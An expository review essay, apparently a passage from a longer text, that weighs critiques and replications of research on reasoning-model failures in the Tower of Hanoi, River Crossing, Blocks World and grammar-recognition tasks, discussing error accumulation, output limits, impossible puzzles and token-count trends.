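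*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by the model Claude Opus, made this objection to measuring difficulty by solution length. Shojaee and colleagues answer that a river crossing with three pairs has a far smaller search space than a Hanoi puzzle with eight disks. This is true, but the size of the space matters only to a solver that has to search it. They also suggest that models have seen fewer large river crossings in training, which is plausible but which they did not test.

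### Output limits and slips in the Tower of Hanoi

Lawsen also argued that the models reached their 64,000-token output limit. At about ten tokens per move, however, a list of moves exceeds that limit only from 13 disks onwards, well after the collapse. An earlier version of the comment had put the threshold at six or seven disks, assuming that models write out the whole list at every stage of their reasoning. Lawsen corrected this and suggested instead that models choose to stop early. In one reply that Lawsen cites, the model wrote that it was cutting the list short to keep it from getting too long.

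Saving space does not explain most of the failures. A model that stopped early only to save space would leave a correct but unfinished list of moves. Shojaee and colleagues found illegal moves, typically around move 40 or 50 with eight disks and around move 100 with ten. They have since dropped puzzles with more than 12 disks.

A replication by Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, supports the same conclusion. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each prompt from the position it had reached. The model, tested ten times at each size, still failed consistently with about eight or more disks.

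Accumulated slips explain early mistakes better than output limits do. As on long chains, an error rate of 1% per move would mean that half of all attempts contain a mistake by about move 69, whether the full solution takes 255 moves or 1,023. Early mistakes are therefore not evidence that the model lacks a method. Asking for a few moves at a time does not remove the problem, because one mistake anywhere still ruins the attempt.

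The collapse can also look more dramatic than it is. Each extra disk slightly more than doubles the number of moves, so if the error rate per move stayed constant, adding a disk would roughly square the accuracy. R1 solved 18.2% of the puzzles with eight disks, so it would solve about 3.3% with nine. A model with that true success rate has a better than 40% chance of failing all 25 attempts.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports this explanation. Models had to give the first moves of a ten-disk puzzle whose disks had shuffled labels, so they could not recite a memorised list. Accuracy fell as the number of requested moves grew, and the decline fitted a mathematical model in which small random errors accumulate.

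Some critics blamed the failures on sampling, the randomness in how a model picks each token. Shojaee and colleagues turned sampling off for R1, which then failed slightly earlier, at eight disks instead of nine. Random sampling is therefore not the main cause, but a model that always picks the most likely token can still pick a wrong one.

Two observations fit less well with a constant rate of slips. Claude sometimes made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve, perhaps because more disks make each position harder to track. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns, the pair began to struggle at four disks, which need only 15 moves. In most trials they made legal moves back and forth without getting closer to the solution, which is a failure to follow a plan.

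*LEAD* (2026) puts the best strategy in the prompt and requires models to write out the position after every move. This shows whether a model's first mistake was choosing a bad move or updating the position incorrectly.

### River crossings with and without a solution

Lawsen's strongest objection is that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. A boat that holds three people can carry at most five pairs across safely, but the original experiment also used this boat in puzzles with six or more pairs. The simulator marked every answer to these puzzles as a failure, even if the model correctly answered that there was no solution.

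Shojaee and colleagues removed these puzzles. They point out that most of the models they tested already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved. That result still holds, and the length of the solution can't explain it. But it does not apply to reasoning models in general, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with three pairs in the replication.

Gemini also solved puzzles with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. These need no search, although Dellibarda Varela and colleagues present the task as highly complex. Two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is over. Each actor always stays with their own agent, so every crossing is safe. Moving 100 pairs takes 197 crossings. The result shows that Gemini could write nearly 200 correct moves when each one was easy to derive.

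Gemini had the most trouble with puzzles that had four or five pairs and a boat for three. Five pairs can cross in 11 trips, far fewer than 100 pairs need. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues place the five-pair puzzle at a boundary like a phase transition, where there are very few solutions and each requires precise planning. The comparison is loose, since these are single puzzles and not random samples, but the difficulty does come from how few safe choices there are.

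Lawsen also objected that the original Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest sequence of moves, although the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest sequence is NP-hard in general, while a fairly short one is easy to find. The prompt in the revised paper asks only for a sequence. This objection could matter for large stacks, but it hardly explains why R1 solved only 44.1% of the puzzles with four blocks.

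### Writing a program and following one

Lawsen asked several models for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks, instead of the 32,767 moves themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics and reported no exact scores.

The program that solves the Tower of Hanoi is short and appears in many textbooks. To move N disks, it moves the top N − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the N − 1 disks back on top of it. A model can write this from memory, so success is weak evidence of reasoning, but it does show that the models' failures did not come from ignorance of the method. Shojaee and colleagues give a similar reason for banning tools. They argue that such programs are probably in the training data and would therefore reveal little about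 how a model reasons.

A better test would change the puzzle so that the textbook program no longer works, for example by starting with the disks spread over all three pegs. A model that can reason about why the program works could adapt it, while a model that has only memorized it would probably print the standard version.

When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm in the prompt, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The researchers take this as evidence that the models have trouble carrying out logical steps as well as finding a solution. That conclusion is reasonable for Hanoi, because the models could probably already produce the algorithm, and supplying it could not make their execution more accurate.

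Checker Jumping was added to show that the result was not specific to a famous algorithm. But the algorithm supplied for it is plain trial and error, which tries every legal move and backtracks at dead ends. A model that follows it still has to do the whole search, so the lack of improvement on this puzzle is not evidence that models cannot follow a solution they have been given.

### Less reasoning on harder puzzles

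The reasoning models generated more reasoning tokens as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. They then generated fewer, although most were well below their token limits. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. R1 and o3-mini behaved similarly on the deep graphs of DeepRD.

Shojaee and colleagues call this a fundamental limit on how reasoning scales, but the token counts alone do not establish that. According to Lawsen, models often skip the intermediate positions on large Hanoi puzzles and go straight to the final list of moves. Their reasoning then gets shorter even though the answer gets longer. A model may also have learned in training that very long answers rarely earn a reward.

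Counting tokens over a whole attempt can also mislead. In the step-by-step version of Hanoi, an attempt ends at the first mistake, so a model that fails early uses few tokens in total. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues therefore looked at the average tokens per request, which also rose and then fell as the number of disks increased. They conclude that the model recognises when it cannot solve a puzzle, but they did not measure this recognition independently.

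The solutions inside Claude's reasoning are more informative. On easy puzzles, Claude often found the correct solution early and then explored wrong ones. On medium puzzles, it usually found the correct solution late, after several wrong attempts. On the hardest puzzles, it found no correct solution and often stuck to an early wrong answer. This is evidence that Claude could correct itself within a limited range of difficulty.

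### Nine tasks in April 2026

Utsho and colleagues gave newer models nine tasks, including three of the original four puzzles. They tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each task has its own difficulty scale, which runs from 1 to 5 or 6.

| Task | Results |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | All models pass levels 1 and 2; only Gemini and DeepSeek pass level 4 |
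| Checker Jumping | Several models fail from level 2; GPT-5 Pro lasts longest |
| River Crossing | Only Gemini and GPT-5 Pro are reliable at higher levels |
| Measuring water with two jugs | All pass level 3; only Gemini passes level 4, and none passes level 5 |
| SAT | Most fail from level 3; GPT-5 Pro passes level 6 |
| Rubik's Cube | All pass level 3; only DeepSeek passes level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi pass level 1; none passes a higher level |

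GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of all cases and Gemini in over 70%. Nearly half of Kimi's attempts produced no complete, readable answer. These count as "collapses" in the study, so the term covers formatting problems and exhausted token budgets as well as failed reasoning.

The ranking of tasks is hard to interpret. The Rubik's Cube prompt includes the sequence of turns that scrambled the cube, so a model can solve it by undoing those turns in reverse order, without searching or picturing the cube. The Sudoku prompt gives the grid as a string of 81 characters, which may be hard to read as rows and columns. These differences could explain how a model can solve a Rubik's Cube but fail an easy Sudoku. Utsho and colleagues also report a single outcome for each model, task and level, so small differences between models could be due to chance.

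There appear to be no published results on these puzzles from the strongest models of late 2026. The nearest evidence about slips comes from much simpler tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November 2026 on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and similar questions. Most of the wrong answers involved images, so these figures do not predict how well the models would list Hanoi moves.

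### Grammars and a change of method

A drop in accuracy or token count does not reveal whether a model changed its method. Petty, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RELIC*, looked for such a change in the reasoning itself. They gave models a made-up grammar and asked whether it could produce a given string of symbols. A very small grammar of the same kind has five rules:

- S → X Y
- X → P Q
- P → red
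- Q → green
- Y → blue

Starting from S, the rules can produce "red green blue" but not "green red blue", because X always gives red before green. Producing a string of n symbols takes 2n − 1 rule applications in grammars of this form, so a string of 50 symbols takes 99. A larger grammar may offer many rules for each symbol and many ways to divide the string, so a model has to search or keep a systematic record.

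The standard algorithm keeps such a record. It works out which symbols can produce each short stretch of the string, then uses these results to do the same for longer stretches. Its running time is proportional to the number of rules and to the cube of the string's length, so lengthening the string from 10 to 50 symbols multiplies the running time by 125.

Petty and colleagues generated 200 grammars, with up to 500 rules of each of two kinds, and strings of 1 to 50 symbols. They tested eight models in spring 2025. Their scores give equal weight to both answers, so guessing gives 50%. The best model, o3, scored 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 mini at 63.4%, o4-mini at 59.2% and GPT-4.1 at 53.9%. The other four were close to chance. Accuracy dropped most sharply between 5 and 15 symbols, and no model did better than chance on the largest grammars.

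To find out how the models reached their answers, the researchers had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the three GPT-4.1 models. An answer counted as rule-based only if it contained a full derivation or a rigorous proof that none exists. It counted as heuristic if it relied on features such as length, or on the fact that every symbol in the string occurs somewhere in the grammar. Answers that proposed a program formed a third category. GPT-5's classification matched the majority's for 83% of the 62 answers that the researchers also classified themselves.

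For all three models, the share of rule-based answers peaked on short strings and then fell quickly as the models switched to heuristics. The number of tokens peaked at about the same lengths. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, correctly derived a five-symbol string by trying each way of dividing it, but on long strings it answered "yes" almost every time.

This is more direct evidence of a change of method than anything in the Hanoi experiments. However, the classification counts an answer as heuristic whether the model guesses from the start or begins a proper derivation, gets stuck and then guesses. It also does not check each step, so some of the "rule-based" answers may contain errors.

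A model can also reach a correct verdict through a bad argument. A small version of R1 correctly rejected one string, but its stated reason was that the string did not contain the symbol t27. That symbol was not in the grammar, so its absence was irrelevant.

Token counts for o3 and o4-mini also peaked early and then fell, from which Petty and colleagues conclude that these models must have switched to guessing too, or "quiet quitting". The evidence doesn't establish this, because OpenAI does not publish the models' full reasoning and the counts could have fallen for another reason. The strings that did not fit the rules were random sequences of symbols, and a model can sometimes reject one quickly and correctly, for example if no rule allows its first symbol at the start. Such strings were also more common among the longer ones in the test. The researchers' generator can instead make wrong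 strings by slightly editing correct ones, which would leave fewer quick rejections and make a fall in token counts easier to interpret.
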